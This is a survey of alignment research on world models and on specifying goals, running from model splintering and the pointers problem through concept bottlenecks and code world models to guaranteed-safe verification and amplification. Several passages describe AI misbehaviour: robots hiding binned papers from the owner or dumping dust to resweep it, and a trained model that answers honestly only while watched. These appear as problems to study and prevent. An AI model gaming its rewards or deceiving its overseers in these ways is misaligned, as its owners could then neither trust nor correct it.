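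Stuart Armstrong's talk *“Generalised” models* treats changes in physics, morality and everyday categories as one problem, which he calls model splintering. A category splinters when features that used to occur together no longer do. Suppose people know two kinds of object, "bleggs" and "rubes", which differ in colour, shape, texture and composition. They then find an egg that combines features of both kinds: it is red and furred and contains vanadium. "Clean" splinters in the same way when the floor is bare but the air is full of dust.

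Armstrong represents a model as a set of features, a set of possible environments and a probability distribution $Q$ over them. A relation $r$ links the environments of the old model to those of the new one, and the probabilities must satisfy

$$Q_0(E_0) \le Q_1(r(E_0)), \qquad Q_1(E_1) \le Q_0(r^{-1}(E_1))$$

for all sets of old environments $E_0$ and new environments $E_1$. If every arrangement of particles corresponds to exactly one old state, and the old model gives "clean" a probability of 0.6, then the arrangements that count as clean must also have a total probability of 0.6. But the arrangements in which the window is open might have the same total, so these conditions alone would allow "clean" to become "the window is open". Armstrong acknowledges that his framework doesn't yet handle features or improved probabilities well, and that its transitions between models are not so easy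 to understand.

His suggestion that agents should be conservative when their models splinter seems more useful for now. A robot that applied all three rules for "clean" could detect that they conflict over the fan, and ask the owner before switching it on. This doesn't require a correct translation, but it fails if all the rules share a mistake.

### Goals that refer to a person's own model

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that the difficulty begins with people, before any AI changes its model. People have world models too, and what they value depends on the latent variables in those models. If $X$ stands for these variables, a rational person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

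$$\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid a]$$

where the expectation comes from the person's own model. The owner's utility function $u$ might depend on whether the papers are safe, which the owner infers from what they see. It can also depend on things the owner will never find out, such as whether a stranger is happy.

People want these things to be true, not just to believe them. But the variables may not correspond to anything outside the person's model. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, while an AI with a better model may have no variable to use as the input to $u$.

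Wentworth shows how several ways of learning people's values run into this. Suppose an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news of mass graves, but doesn't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may then learn that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news. An owner who ranks photos of rooms might likewise teach the robot to close the lid after binning the papers.

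Having people rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would work if they reasoned perfectly and had an accurate model. Real people can't predict all the effects of an action, and some actions don't fit their model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a premodern person's model. Observing people's choices isn't enough either, because those choices depend on their estimates, including any errors, and can't be used to infer how much they value things they can't influence.

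Some concepts should still be identifiable in another model. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that examining one tree gives information about others. Even an AI with a very different model would have reason to represent that pattern, because it helps with prediction.

Wentworth concludes that the hard part is the pointers, not the values. This seems right for trees, but less so for "clean". Choosing between the three rules requires deciding whether the owner minds dust in the air, which is a question about values. Ghosts also raise a question about values, because someone who learns that there are none might drop the goal or start to care about how people remember the dead, and a more accurate model can't determine which they would want.

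### Searching the model for the owner's goals

An accurate world model of a home has to predict the owner's behaviour, so it may already contain information about what the owner wants. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022), which came out of a research training programme under Wentworth, proposes extracting that information. The proposal assumes an agent like EfficientZero, with a world model and a separate, hand-written search over actions.

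1. The engineers train the world model only to predict observations.
2. A program called the Agentometer, together with one that recognises the owner, estimates which policy the owner follows according to the model.
3. A second program, the Utiliscope, infers which utility functions over sequences of latent states would make sense of that policy.
4. The search then picks the actions whose predicted outcomes score best on the inferred utility function.

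The Utiliscope prefers utility functions that are simple and that the owner pursues well. In the simplest version, the probability of a utility function $U$ is

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{p(U)}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$, and $p(U)$ is the chance that a random policy would do at least as well by $U$ as the owner does. Suppose there are only three candidates.

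| Candidate goal | Length $K$ | Chance $p$ that a random policy does as well | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on the desk | 20 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| Papers out of sight | 20 bits | 1 in 50 | 4% |
| Papers on the desk, except when the owner forgot | 26 bits | 1 in 4,000 | 6% |

The third goal fits the owner's behaviour best, but loses because it is 6 bits longer. The method is supposed to handle irrational people this way, by treating a forgotten paper as a mistake rather than a goal.

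But the length of a goal depends on the model's ontology. Suppose defining papers and desks takes 30 extra bits in a model of particles, while an irrelevant goal still takes 20 bits and half of all random policies achieve it as well as the owner does. The irrelevant goal would then be about two million times more probable than "papers on the desk". According to the proposal itself, an unfamiliar ontology could bias the result towards strange utility functions. So the proposal needs at least a partial solution to ontology identification before it can start.

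The search could also pick out the wrong agent, such as a thermostat instead of its owner. The thermostat has a simpler goal and pursues it more reliably, so the program that recognises the owner has to be very robust. The researchers implemented only a very small example of the proposal, with a short list of possible goals, policies and environments. After criticising their own plan, they concluded that nobody yet knows how to identify the separate agents or computations inside a neural-network world model. One of them also came to think the main problem was the risk that the trained components develop goals of their own.

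### Correcting for what the owner believes

The owner's feedback is a more direct source of information, but it depends on what the owner believes happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the learning algorithm had a model of what they believed, it could attribute their approval to grasping.

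Lang and Forré assume that a person judges events by a list of features. Each feature $\omega$ has a value $R_\omega$ to the person. The true score of an event and the person's feedback are

$$G = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{feedback}} = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

where $\lambda_\omega$ is how far the feature is really present and $\epsilon_\omega$ is how far the person believes it is.

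Suppose the two features are "papers filed" and "papers binned". The robot bins the papers and closes the lid. The owner sees a bare floor, believes the robot filed them, and gives a score of 5. An ordinary reward model would learn that binning is worth 5. An algorithm given the owner's belief would learn that filing is worth 5 but nothing about binning, since any value for binning would fit the score.

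More feedback can remove this ambiguity, even if the owner is never certain what happened. Suppose a blurry photo leaves the owner thinking both features equally likely, and the owner gives it −1.5. Then $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times R_{\text{binned}} = -1.5$, so binning has a reward of −8. The algorithm can then assign that reward to hidden binning, although the owner would have given it 5. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when scaling and adding the beliefs a person forms across all observations can produce every combination of features possible in the environment.

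The result is useful because it specifies what feedback is missing. But it assumes that the algorithm knows both what the owner believes and what really happened. If the algorithm wrongly assumed that the owner had seen the papers go into the bin, it would learn that binning is worth 5. To find out what really happened, it would have to identify "papers binned" in the world model, which is the original problem.

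Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to list a person's features exactly. They show that a larger set of features is enough if a linear map, which only scales and adds, can turn it into the person's own features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest taking this larger set from the internal representations of large general-purpose models. They haven't tested this theoretical proposal, and a larger set leaves more values for the feedback to determine.

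Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, use a similar linear map to measure how well a robot's features match a person's. If $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ are the robot's and the person's representations of the same situation $s$, the score is

$$\psi = -\min_F \sum_s \lVert F^\top \phi_R - \phi_H \rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

The first term is the error that remains after the best linear map $F$ translates the robot's features. The second penalises every extra number in the robot's representation, because irrelevant details can lead the robot to learn false patterns. In the paper's example of a missing feature, a robot is rewarded for collecting dust, so it dumps dust on the floor to sweep it up again. Its representation includes the amount collected but not whether the floor stays clean.

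A model can contain information that a linear map can't extract, as with the ball's position in one layer of DIAMOND. Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that more structured representations match people's better but always take more human effort. For a cleaning robot, someone has to label rooms or list features, and no one can tell from the score that a feature was left out because nobody thought of it.

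### Attaching the reward to symbols

Instead of searching a finished model for human concepts, designers can reserve a place for them during training. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, modify DreamerV3 so that it predicts reward only through variables that people have named, such as the agent's coordinates. The rest of the latent state stays opaque. If $z$ is the full latent state and $s$ the named variables, the probability of a reward $r$ is

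$$P(r \mid z) = \sum_s P(r \mid s)\, P(s \mid z)$$

The model learns $P(s \mid z)$, and the user specifies $P(r \mid s)$. Suppose the goal is to reach column 4, row 7 of a grid. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to column 4 and 0.8 to row 7, and treats the two as independent, the predicted chance of reward is 0.72. The user can change the goal by editing the coordinates, and the agent can plan for the new goal without collecting new data.

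Tamassia and colleagues trained agents in four versions of a four-room maze and in a Sokoban puzzle, then moved the goal, for example from the top-right room to the bottom-left. Agents whose models had received correct labels for the named variables in every state reached the new goals in 75.6 per cent of trials by planning alone. Those whose models had labels for only a few important places, such as the centre of each room, succeeded in 69.6 per cent. The same planner with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3 per cent, so most of the failures probably came from the limited search and not from the learned models.

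In another test, the researchers trained new policies inside the learned models. With full labels, the policies adapted almost immediately to all five new goals. Ordinary Dreamer adapted to only one, even though it could use old data relabelled with the new rewards. But in two of the environments, it had never reliably learned the original task.

This is the strongest evidence that people can state a new goal in terms of a learned model's contents and have the agent pursue it. But the named variables were only coordinates of the agent or the boxes. The method also works only if the variables represent what their names suggest. A model trained without labels can learn any variables that predict reward in the original task. A model trained with only a few labels may classify unlabelled places as a labelled one, so the agent expects a reward where there is none. Tamassia and colleagues reduce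 this risk by penalising overconfident predictions.

A new goal can also use only variables chosen before training, much as Somniloquy's goals can use only concepts that its narrator can express. If "papers" isn't one of those variables, the owner can't ask the robot to protect the papers, even if the opaque part of the model tracks them well.

Named variables would partly protect a goal from an ontological crisis. When engineers retrain the model, they can keep the reward rule and change only the link from latent states to named variables. But they have to learn that link from labelled examples. If the examples include only untouched and vacuumed rooms, the new link for "clean" could follow any of the three rules for counting dirt.

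### Representing a concept without pursuing it

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues that being able to read and edit an AI's world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. A commenter objected that two agents with the same ontology can have very different purposes. For example, a burglar and a guard may have the same model of a building with a diamond inside, and reading that model wouldn't reveal which of them wants the diamond.

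The essay's author replied that the model isn't supposed to supply the goal, since an agent can understand what a paperclip is without wanting paperclips. The plan is to train a world model, find the relevant concepts in it, and then build a different agent whose goal refers to those concepts. In a small example of this, Tamassia and colleagues trained new policies on goals they had written themselves.

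The reply answers the objection, but people must still choose a goal and build an agent that pursues it. The essay considers "human values" as a possible goal, since a model that predicts people may well represent what they want, but warns that people may be too inconsistent for the phrase to refer to anything definite. The goal could instead refer to the process by which people work out their values. In the comments, the author says that such indirect goals, or willingness to accept correction, are more likely to have a clear counterpart in the model.

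A new agent trained on the chosen definition could still learn a different goal, as the key-collecting agent did. A decision-time planner that scores rollouts with the definition avoids this problem, but it relies more heavily on the definition being correct. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is harmful but gets a high score under the definition. Someone who checks 100 random plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while a planner that compares a million will probably find about ten and will choose one if it scores best.

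## World models built from parts that people can read

Tamassia and colleagues named only a few of a world model's variables. Other designs make every input to a decision a named concept, or replace the neural network with a computer program or with sentences. Readers have no latent vector to decode, but people have to supply things that a network might not need, such as a list of concepts or a detector that finds the objects in an image.

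### Forcing an agent to use named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer in which every number has a human name and through which all information must pass. One part of the system, $g$, computes the concepts from the input $x$, and another part, $f$, computes the output from the concepts alone:

$$y = f(g(x))$$

The cleaning robot's concepts might include "papers on the floor" and "distance from gripper to glass", and its motor commands could then depend on its concepts alone.

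In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents of this kind, called SCoBots, for nine Atari games. SCoBots have the bottleneck in their policy and have no world model, but a world model could use the same construction.

1. An extractor lists the objects in the last few frames, with their type, position, size and colour.
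2. Fixed functions written by people compute relations, such as the distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these concepts, using PPO.
4. An algorithm copies the network's choices into a decision tree, which then plays the game.

A reader can follow each decision through the tree. In a skiing game, for example, one agent steered right because its signed distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

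SCoBots roughly matched or beat ordinary networks trained on pixels in all nine games, but people had helped them by removing irrelevant concepts and, in some games, adding rewards. Training took 7.5 hours on average, compared with 10.8 for the ordinary networks, but only because the extractor read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory. When the researchers simulated an extractor that missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned well in every game except Kangaroo.

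The most useful result came from Pong, where the tree chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball, with a correlation above 0.99. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, SCoBots and ordinary networks both played at about the level of random moves. Saliency maps of the ordinary networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem. The researchers fixed it in SCoBots by removing the opponent from the list of objects. This is good evidence that a readable policy can reveal a shortcut that explanations of an opaque policy miss.

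### How information leaks through a bottleneck

In Pong, the concept "opponent's position" was labeled correctly but also contained information about the ball's position. Researchers call it leakage when a concept carries information that its name doesn't cover. Leakage can also happen in less visible ways.

Suppose the concept "papers on the floor" is a probability, and the owner reads 0.9 or above as "yes". The part of the network that computes concepts could output 0.912 when the papers are near the door and 0.957 when they are near the window. The owner would see "yes" in both cases, but the part that picks actions could learn the difference. Training both parts together on reward encourages this, because information about where the papers are helps the robot. An owner who raised the value to 0.957 to express more certainty would then send the robot to the window.

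SCoBots block most leakage of this kind because their extractor is trained separately and their relations are fixed functions, so reward can't change what "distance" means. Rounding each concept to yes or no also leaves less room for hidden information. Other designs deliberately let some information bypass the named concepts. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier system for several cooperating agents, with an optional layer that passes unnamed information to the part that selects actions. Without a bypass, the reader sees everything the decision depends on, but the agent can't respond to anything its designers forgot to name. SCoBots, for instance, have no concept for maze layout, which an agent needs in MsPacman.

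### Learning the rules of a game as a program

A program can represent how things change as well as what is there. An early form of this approach is theory-based reinforcement learning, which Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent, EMPA, receives a list of objects and their positions. It learns a description of the game in a small specialised language, covering how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what counts as winning or losing. It scores a candidate description $\theta$ with Bayes' rule:

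$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

A description scores well if it was plausible to begin with and makes the observed states $s$ likely given the actions $a$. To learn more, EMPA plans how to bring together types of object it hasn't yet seen touch.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Its learning efficiency, which combines how many levels it won with how fast, was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. A standard deep-learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. But EMPA's language for describing rules came from the same video-game competition that inspired the games, so it could express every rule EMPA needed. An agent in a home might need rules that its language can't express.

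Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, replaced the specialised language with ordinary Python and had GPT-4 write the program.

1. The agent takes at least ten actions and records the state before and after each one, along with any reward.
2. GPT-4 reads a sample of these records and writes two functions, one that predicts the next state and one that computes the reward for a given goal.
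3. The system runs the program on all the records and sends GPT-4 the ones it got wrong, so that GPT-4 can revise it. This can repeat up to 50 times.
4. A planner uses the best program to choose actions. If a new observation contradicts the program, revision starts again.

An invented example shows how one counterexample changes a program. In a game on a single row of squares, the player pushes a crate to the right. After a few moves in open space, a language model might write this rule:

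```python
def move_right(player, crate, wall):
    if player + 1 == crate:
        crate = crate + 1
    return player + 1, crate
```

The player then stands on square 3, with the crate on 4 and a wall on 5, and moves right. The program predicts that the player will be on 4 and the crate on 5, but in the game neither moves. Given this counterexample, the language model adds a condition:

```python
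def move_right(player, crate, wall):
    if player + 1 == crate:
        if crate + 1 == wall:
            return player, crate
        crate = crate + 1
    return player + 1, crate
```

The new program matches every recorded move, but it would wrongly let a player on square 4 walk into the wall when no crate is in the way, a case the records don't include. The language model could also have added a special case for squares 3, 4 and 5, which would fit the records equally well but fail if the wall were somewhere else. A person could spot either mistake by reading the code, which isn't possible with a list of network weights.

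In Sokoban, WorldCoder built a usable model from 50 actions, using about 400,000 language-model tokens at a cost of roughly $15. It could then plan as many moves as it needed without using the language model again. Deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included text about Sokoban, though a language model choosing moves directly solved only 15 per cent of basic levels. The method also requires an environment that is fully visible, has no randomness and can be described in discrete symbols.

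The reward function is also readable, but it needs careful interpretation. Tang and colleagues require the program to be optimistic, meaning that it must predict that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. An agent that has to open a door but has never earned a reward might therefore write a function that rewards touching the key. The agent can then try this, and it revises the function if no reward arrives. An overseer who read the code before then would find a guess the agent had made to guide its exploration.

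### Combining hundreds of small programs

Searching for one large program gets harder as the environment gets more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small ones instead. Each covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system turns each program's output into a probability distribution and multiplies the distributions together:

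$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions and $\theta_i$ for the weight of program $i$. The system fits the weights to the recorded play and deletes programs whose weights are too low.

Suppose the player tries to move left while touching a wall. A program about movement, with a weight of 1, gives a 90 per cent chance of velocity −2 and a 10 per cent chance of velocity 0. A program about walls, with a weight of 2, gives the same velocities chances of 20 and 80 per cent. The weighted products are $0.9 \times 0.2^2 = 0.036$ and $0.1 \times 0.8^2 = 0.064$, so the model predicts a 64 per cent chance that the player stays put. Someone who read only the movement program would expect the player to move.

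The researchers tested PoE-World on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. From less than a minute of recorded play, PoE-World produced more than 4,000 lines of code for Montezuma's Revenge. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines and wrongly predicted that the player could fly. With PoE-World's model, a planner reached the first key in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 on a rearranged map. PPO never scored on either map, even after 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points. The other methods did worse with little data, but PPO won by 17 after long training.

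On 1,000 random frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31 per cent of the time. It also had hard constraints that ruled out physically impossible scenes. Removing them cut the planner's successes from 5 to 2 but lowered accuracy only to 30 per cent. An overseer therefore can't judge from average accuracy whether such a model is good enough to plan with.

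PoE-World also needs a detector to turn each frame into a list of objects, and the researchers had to repair the detector by hand for both games. An owner couldn't read four thousand lines of code before a robot acts, but a programmer could study them in advance and reuse that understanding for every later plan.

In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent writes the rules for how a scene changes, and a learned video model turns the resulting state into realistic images. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), code has a general advantage over asking a language model to predict each step because it runs deterministically, so people can replay and check a prediction separately from the language model that wrote the code.

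### Whether agents need an executable model

These results don't show whether the program helps, or whether a good language model would do as well with written notes. Rodionov (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. Four versions of one coding agent had to maintain different things:

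- a description of the game in words
- a description and a program
- the same, with regular prompts to simplify the program
- the same again, with tools for checking that the program reproduced every recorded frame exactly

All four could write and run short scripts. The score combines levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with people playing for the first time. The last column shows how many times more tokens the checked version used than the words-only version, with tokens weighted by price.

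| Language model and effort | Words only | With program | With simplification | With exact checks | Relative token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | Not tested | Not tested | 99.0 | 2.8 |
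| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 98.8 | 3.4 |

Requiring the agent to write a program, but not checking it, lowered the score in three of four settings. The checked version always scored highest, though sometimes by a small margin, and it also had templates and fixed interfaces that the others lacked. Switching to a better language model usually affected the score more than any change to how the agent stored its model of the game. Each agent played each game only once, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games were public, so those two models may have seen the games in training.

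Every version kept a description people could read, which helps with oversight, but nothing forced the agent to act on it. Rodionov instructed the checked agent to use its planner, but the surrounding software didn't enforce this. The language model chose the actions, and its reasons could differ from what it had written down. A WorldCoder agent is easier to oversee in this respect because, apart from occasional random moves, its planner picks actions by running the program.

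*Memento 3* (2026) cites a system called Tycho, whose developers found that a model can reproduce past transitions more accurately without improving the agent's decisions, if the agent has misidentified its objective or uses the model badly.

### Predicting the next state in words

Many more people can read sentences than code. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta, the Vision Language World Model (VLWM), that learns from ordinary videos and predicts in language. It infers the goal from what the camera has seen, then writes a sequence that alternates actions with the changes they cause. For the cleaning robot, a sequence might be "pick up the papers; the floor is clear and the papers are in the gripper; open the bin; the bin is ready".

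VLWM can write one plan directly or generate several possible futures and choose among them. In the second mode, a critic model estimates how far each described outcome is from the desired one, and the system picks the closest. VLWM's sentences help determine the plan in this mode, whereas Somniloquy's sentences describe a rollout made of latent vectors. VLWM therefore has no separate translation step that could misreport a prediction. But the critic can't account for a detail the sentences leave out, such as a glass next to the papers. The critic is also an opaque network, so the owner can read the options but can't see why one scored best.

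Choosing among several predicted futures raised VLWM's Elo score, a rating based here on people's pairwise comparisons of plans, by 27 per cent. This percentage is hard to interpret because Elo ratings have no natural zero. A rise from 1,000 to 1,270 would mean winning about 83 per cent of comparisons against plans made without this step, while a rise from 500 to 635, also 27 per cent, would mean winning about 69 per cent. People's preference for a plan also does not show that the predicted changes would happen.

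The agent in *Memento 3* keeps a rulebook in plain language and a program that implements it. The system checks the program by replaying recorded transitions, and a language model judges whether the program matches the rulebook. This suits an owner who can't read Python, but its weak point is that the owner has to rely on the language model to notice any mismatch. If the rulebook states that the robot never moves a full glass and the code contains an exception, replay won't reveal the difference.

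### Why a label may not match its meaning

A part's name is informative only if the design or the training made the part match it. Suppose designers give a neural world model two slots, labelled "strawberry" and "glass", and train it to predict camera images. The encoder might put the glass's position in the strawberry slot and the strawberry's position in the glass slot. If the rest of the network uses the slots accordingly, every prediction is the same as it would be if the slots matched their labels. Training rewards only predictions, so it doesn't favour the arrangement that matches the labels. It could equally produce a model in which each slot holds a mixture of both positions.

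Fixing how the parts behave may not be enough either. Suppose people write a chemistry simulator and let a learning algorithm choose only the initial arrangement of atoms and a rule for converting atoms into predicted images. In the intended solution, a cluster of simulated atoms represents a strawberry. But the algorithm could instead arrange the atoms into a computer that runs a completely different model, and choose a rule that reads the predictions from the computer's memory. Someone looking for a strawberry among the atoms would then find only circuitry. This solution might even predict better than the intended one, because the simulated computer could run a more accurate theory and skip details that don't matter.

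A model's structure guarantees what a part means when it prevents that part from representing anything else. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same pattern detectors all over an image, and training can't change that. But a world model restricted this tightly may be too weak to predict what happens in a kitchen.

Designers can also address the problem by choosing how to divide up the model, without limiting what it can express. The concept of a strawberry should still apply when physical theories change, since people didn't stop recognising strawberries when they learned about quantum fields. So designers could take many different models that fit the observations and extract the information they have in common. A model of a kitchen made of particles and one made of solid objects would both contain the strawberry's position, but only the first would contain the motion of each particle.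 Human concepts are more likely to be in the shared information. This narrows the search for the strawberry, but someone still has to identify which part of that information represents it.

Short programs are less vulnerable to the labelling problem. If someone renamed `wall` to `strawberry` in the crate example, the program would make the same predictions and pass the same checks. But a reader could work out that the "strawberry" is a wall because crates can't move onto it. This is much harder with hundreds of interacting programs. The object names come from the detector, so they are only as reliable as the detector.

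### A plan for a standalone world model

Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes building a world model that is separate from any agent and that researchers could read like a large program. The model would have to be powerful enough to provide knowledge that people could use to make advanced AI safe, such as a method for understanding neural networks completely. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they understand complicated systems by breaking them into parts, such as a body into organs and organs into cells. Ruthenis concludes from this that the world can be described in steps that are each simple given the ones before. This conclusion depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the claim that the world has a structure that different learners will tend to discover.

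The proposed method is compression. A short description avoids repetition, so it has to define shared features once and refer back to them. Suppose a model describes 1,000 glasses with 50 properties each, 40 of which are the same for all of them. Listing everything takes 50,000 entries. Defining "glass" once and listing only the differences takes 10,040, and the definition gives readers a concept they can use.

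To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people know, such as Python. If an unfamiliar language described the world more compactly, the compressed model would have to begin with the shortest possible Python definition of that language. A neural network would make this definition long, because every weight adds to the length. A reader could then start from the Python definitions and learn the new terms one at a time. Ruthenis compares this to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

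The strongest part of the plan is that only the finished model has to be symbolic. Ruthenis argues that earlier symbolic systems failed because searching directly through symbolic structures is a bad way to learn, and this plan could use any search method. The assumption that a short model will be readable is weaker. The shortest program for a task often relies on tricks, such as using one variable for two purposes, that save characters but make the code harder to follow. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes that practical adjustments will fix it.

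It is also unclear whether anyone could find such a model in a reasonable time. Ruthenis notes that translating between programming languages adds only a fixed length, that of an interpreter. This limits how long the readable version needs to be, but finding it could still take too long. The other argument, that human brains build structured models with reasonable resources, is more relevant, although people can't fully put their own models into words. Ruthenis also acknowledges that the approach could be unsafe, because a process powerful enough to produce the model might develop goals of its own, or the model might simulate dangerous agents.

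In September 2025, Ruthenis divided the work into three problems. The theory for learning an abstraction from many examples was well developed. There were ideas but no formal theory for recognising a known abstraction in a new form, such as the same person seen from another angle. Work on automatically sorting raw data into suitable examples had barely begun. Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years.

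### Checking plans against a model that people audit

A less ambitious use of a readable model is to check the plans of an AI that stays opaque. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as having three components: a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that tries to prove that a plan meets the specification according to the model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop the idea.

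For the cleaning robot, people would audit the model of the room and a rule such as "the chance of breaking a glass must be at most 1 in 1,000". The robot's network could produce plans by any method, but the robot would carry out only those that satisfied the rule according to the model, so nobody would have to decode the network. The approach also avoids a weakness of Rodionov's agents, because a plan can't reach the motors without going through the readable model.

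The main objection is that the proof applies only to the model, which may not match the room. Suppose the auditors think there is a 2 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, such as a cat that jumps on the table. If the proof holds otherwise, they can conclude only that the chance of breakage is below $0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02$, or about 2.1 per cent. Almost all of that comes from doubt about the model, so a stricter proof would barely help. Designing the model to allow for a wide range of events, instead of predicting exactly what will happen, can reduce this doubt, but if it allows for too many, no useful plan will pass. The approach is therefore more promising for systems whose parts engineers already understand well than for a home.

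Testing the model on past data can't remove the doubt, because the crate program matched every recorded move and still let the player walk into a wall. Monitoring during execution helps with some errors. Rodionov's checked agent had access to a tool that predicted each action's result, compared it with what happened and stopped the plan at the first mismatch, although the agent's instructions never mentioned the tool. A robot with such a monitor would stop after an unexpected bump against the table, but it would stop too late if the first mismatch was a broken glass.

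## Using amplified human deliberation to build the model and the utility function

People can audit a world model only if it is small enough to check and describes things they understand. Amplification is meant to relax both limits by letting a person split a question and pass the parts to AI assistants. In 2019 Paul Christiano proposed that people with this help could supply both the world model an agent plans with and its utility function, which scores whole outcomes. The proposal assumes that many small pieces of human reasoning can together capture as much about the world as a large neural network does.

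### From one question to a tree of people

Suppose the question is "Should the cleaning robot bin the papers on the floor?" A person with ten minutes and no help would have to guess. With three assistants, the person can ask:

- What are these papers?
- Will the owner need any of them after today?
- Can the owner get a paper back from the bin?

The answers might be "a boarding pass and some flyers", "the boarding pass, on Monday" and "only until Sunday night". The person concludes that the robot should bin the flyers and put the boarding pass on the desk. An assistant can also split its own question into smaller ones, such as when the flight leaves and whether the owner has a copy of the pass.

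In HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), the idealised version, every assistant is a copy of the same person and can ask for help in the same way. If everyone asks ten sub-questions and the tree has six levels below the top, it contains 1,111,111 people. Nobody could employ that many people for each question, but a model can learn to imitate the tree's answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who answers a question with access to a model $M$, and describes training $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. One way to do this is in rounds.

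1. The model learns to imitate the answers a person gives without help.
2. The person answers new questions and may consult the model, say ten times per question.
3. The model learns to give these better answers in a single step, which researchers call distillation.
4. The person answers more questions with the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

In every round, each training question takes one person and ten quick calls to the model. But the tree that the model imitates grows from 1 person to 11, then 111, and reaches 1,111,111 after six rounds of amplification. Hubinger notes that training reaches HCH exactly only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so any real system only approximates it.

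The cost could be modest if the amplified person judges only a few of an agent's decisions. In 2017 Christiano gave an example of costs he would accept. If the amplified person costs 1,000 times as much as the agent but judges only one decision in 10,000, judging adds 10 per cent to the cost of training. Learning a reward from those judgements and making the agent robust might add another 10 per cent.

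It is harder to keep the error rate low. Suppose a single wrong answer anywhere in the tree spoils the final answer, and each person makes a mistake once in a million questions. The tree of 1,111,111 people would then be wrong about two times in three. Real trees may tolerate some mistakes, but people would have to split questions in ways that let them catch errors.

The model could also learn something other than imitation, such as answering honestly only while people are checking. Hubinger proposes that the amplified person inspect the model with transparency tools in every round, ideally before it has learned to deceive, because a model that was already deceptive might hide this from its inspectors.

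### Planning with two distributions

Christiano's earlier plan was to train policies on rewards from an amplified overseer, and he expected agents that plan extensively with a world model to be a sticking point. The 2019 proposal addresses these agents. HCH, or a model trained to approximate it, produces one probability distribution over world models and another over utility functions. An ordinary search algorithm, such as Monte Carlo tree search, then looks for a good plan. If $P(m)$ is the probability of world model $m$, $Q(U)$ the probability of utility function $U$, and $m(a)$ the outcome that $m$ predicts for plan $a$, the simplest version chooses

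$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_m P(m)\sum_U Q(U)\,U(m(a))$$

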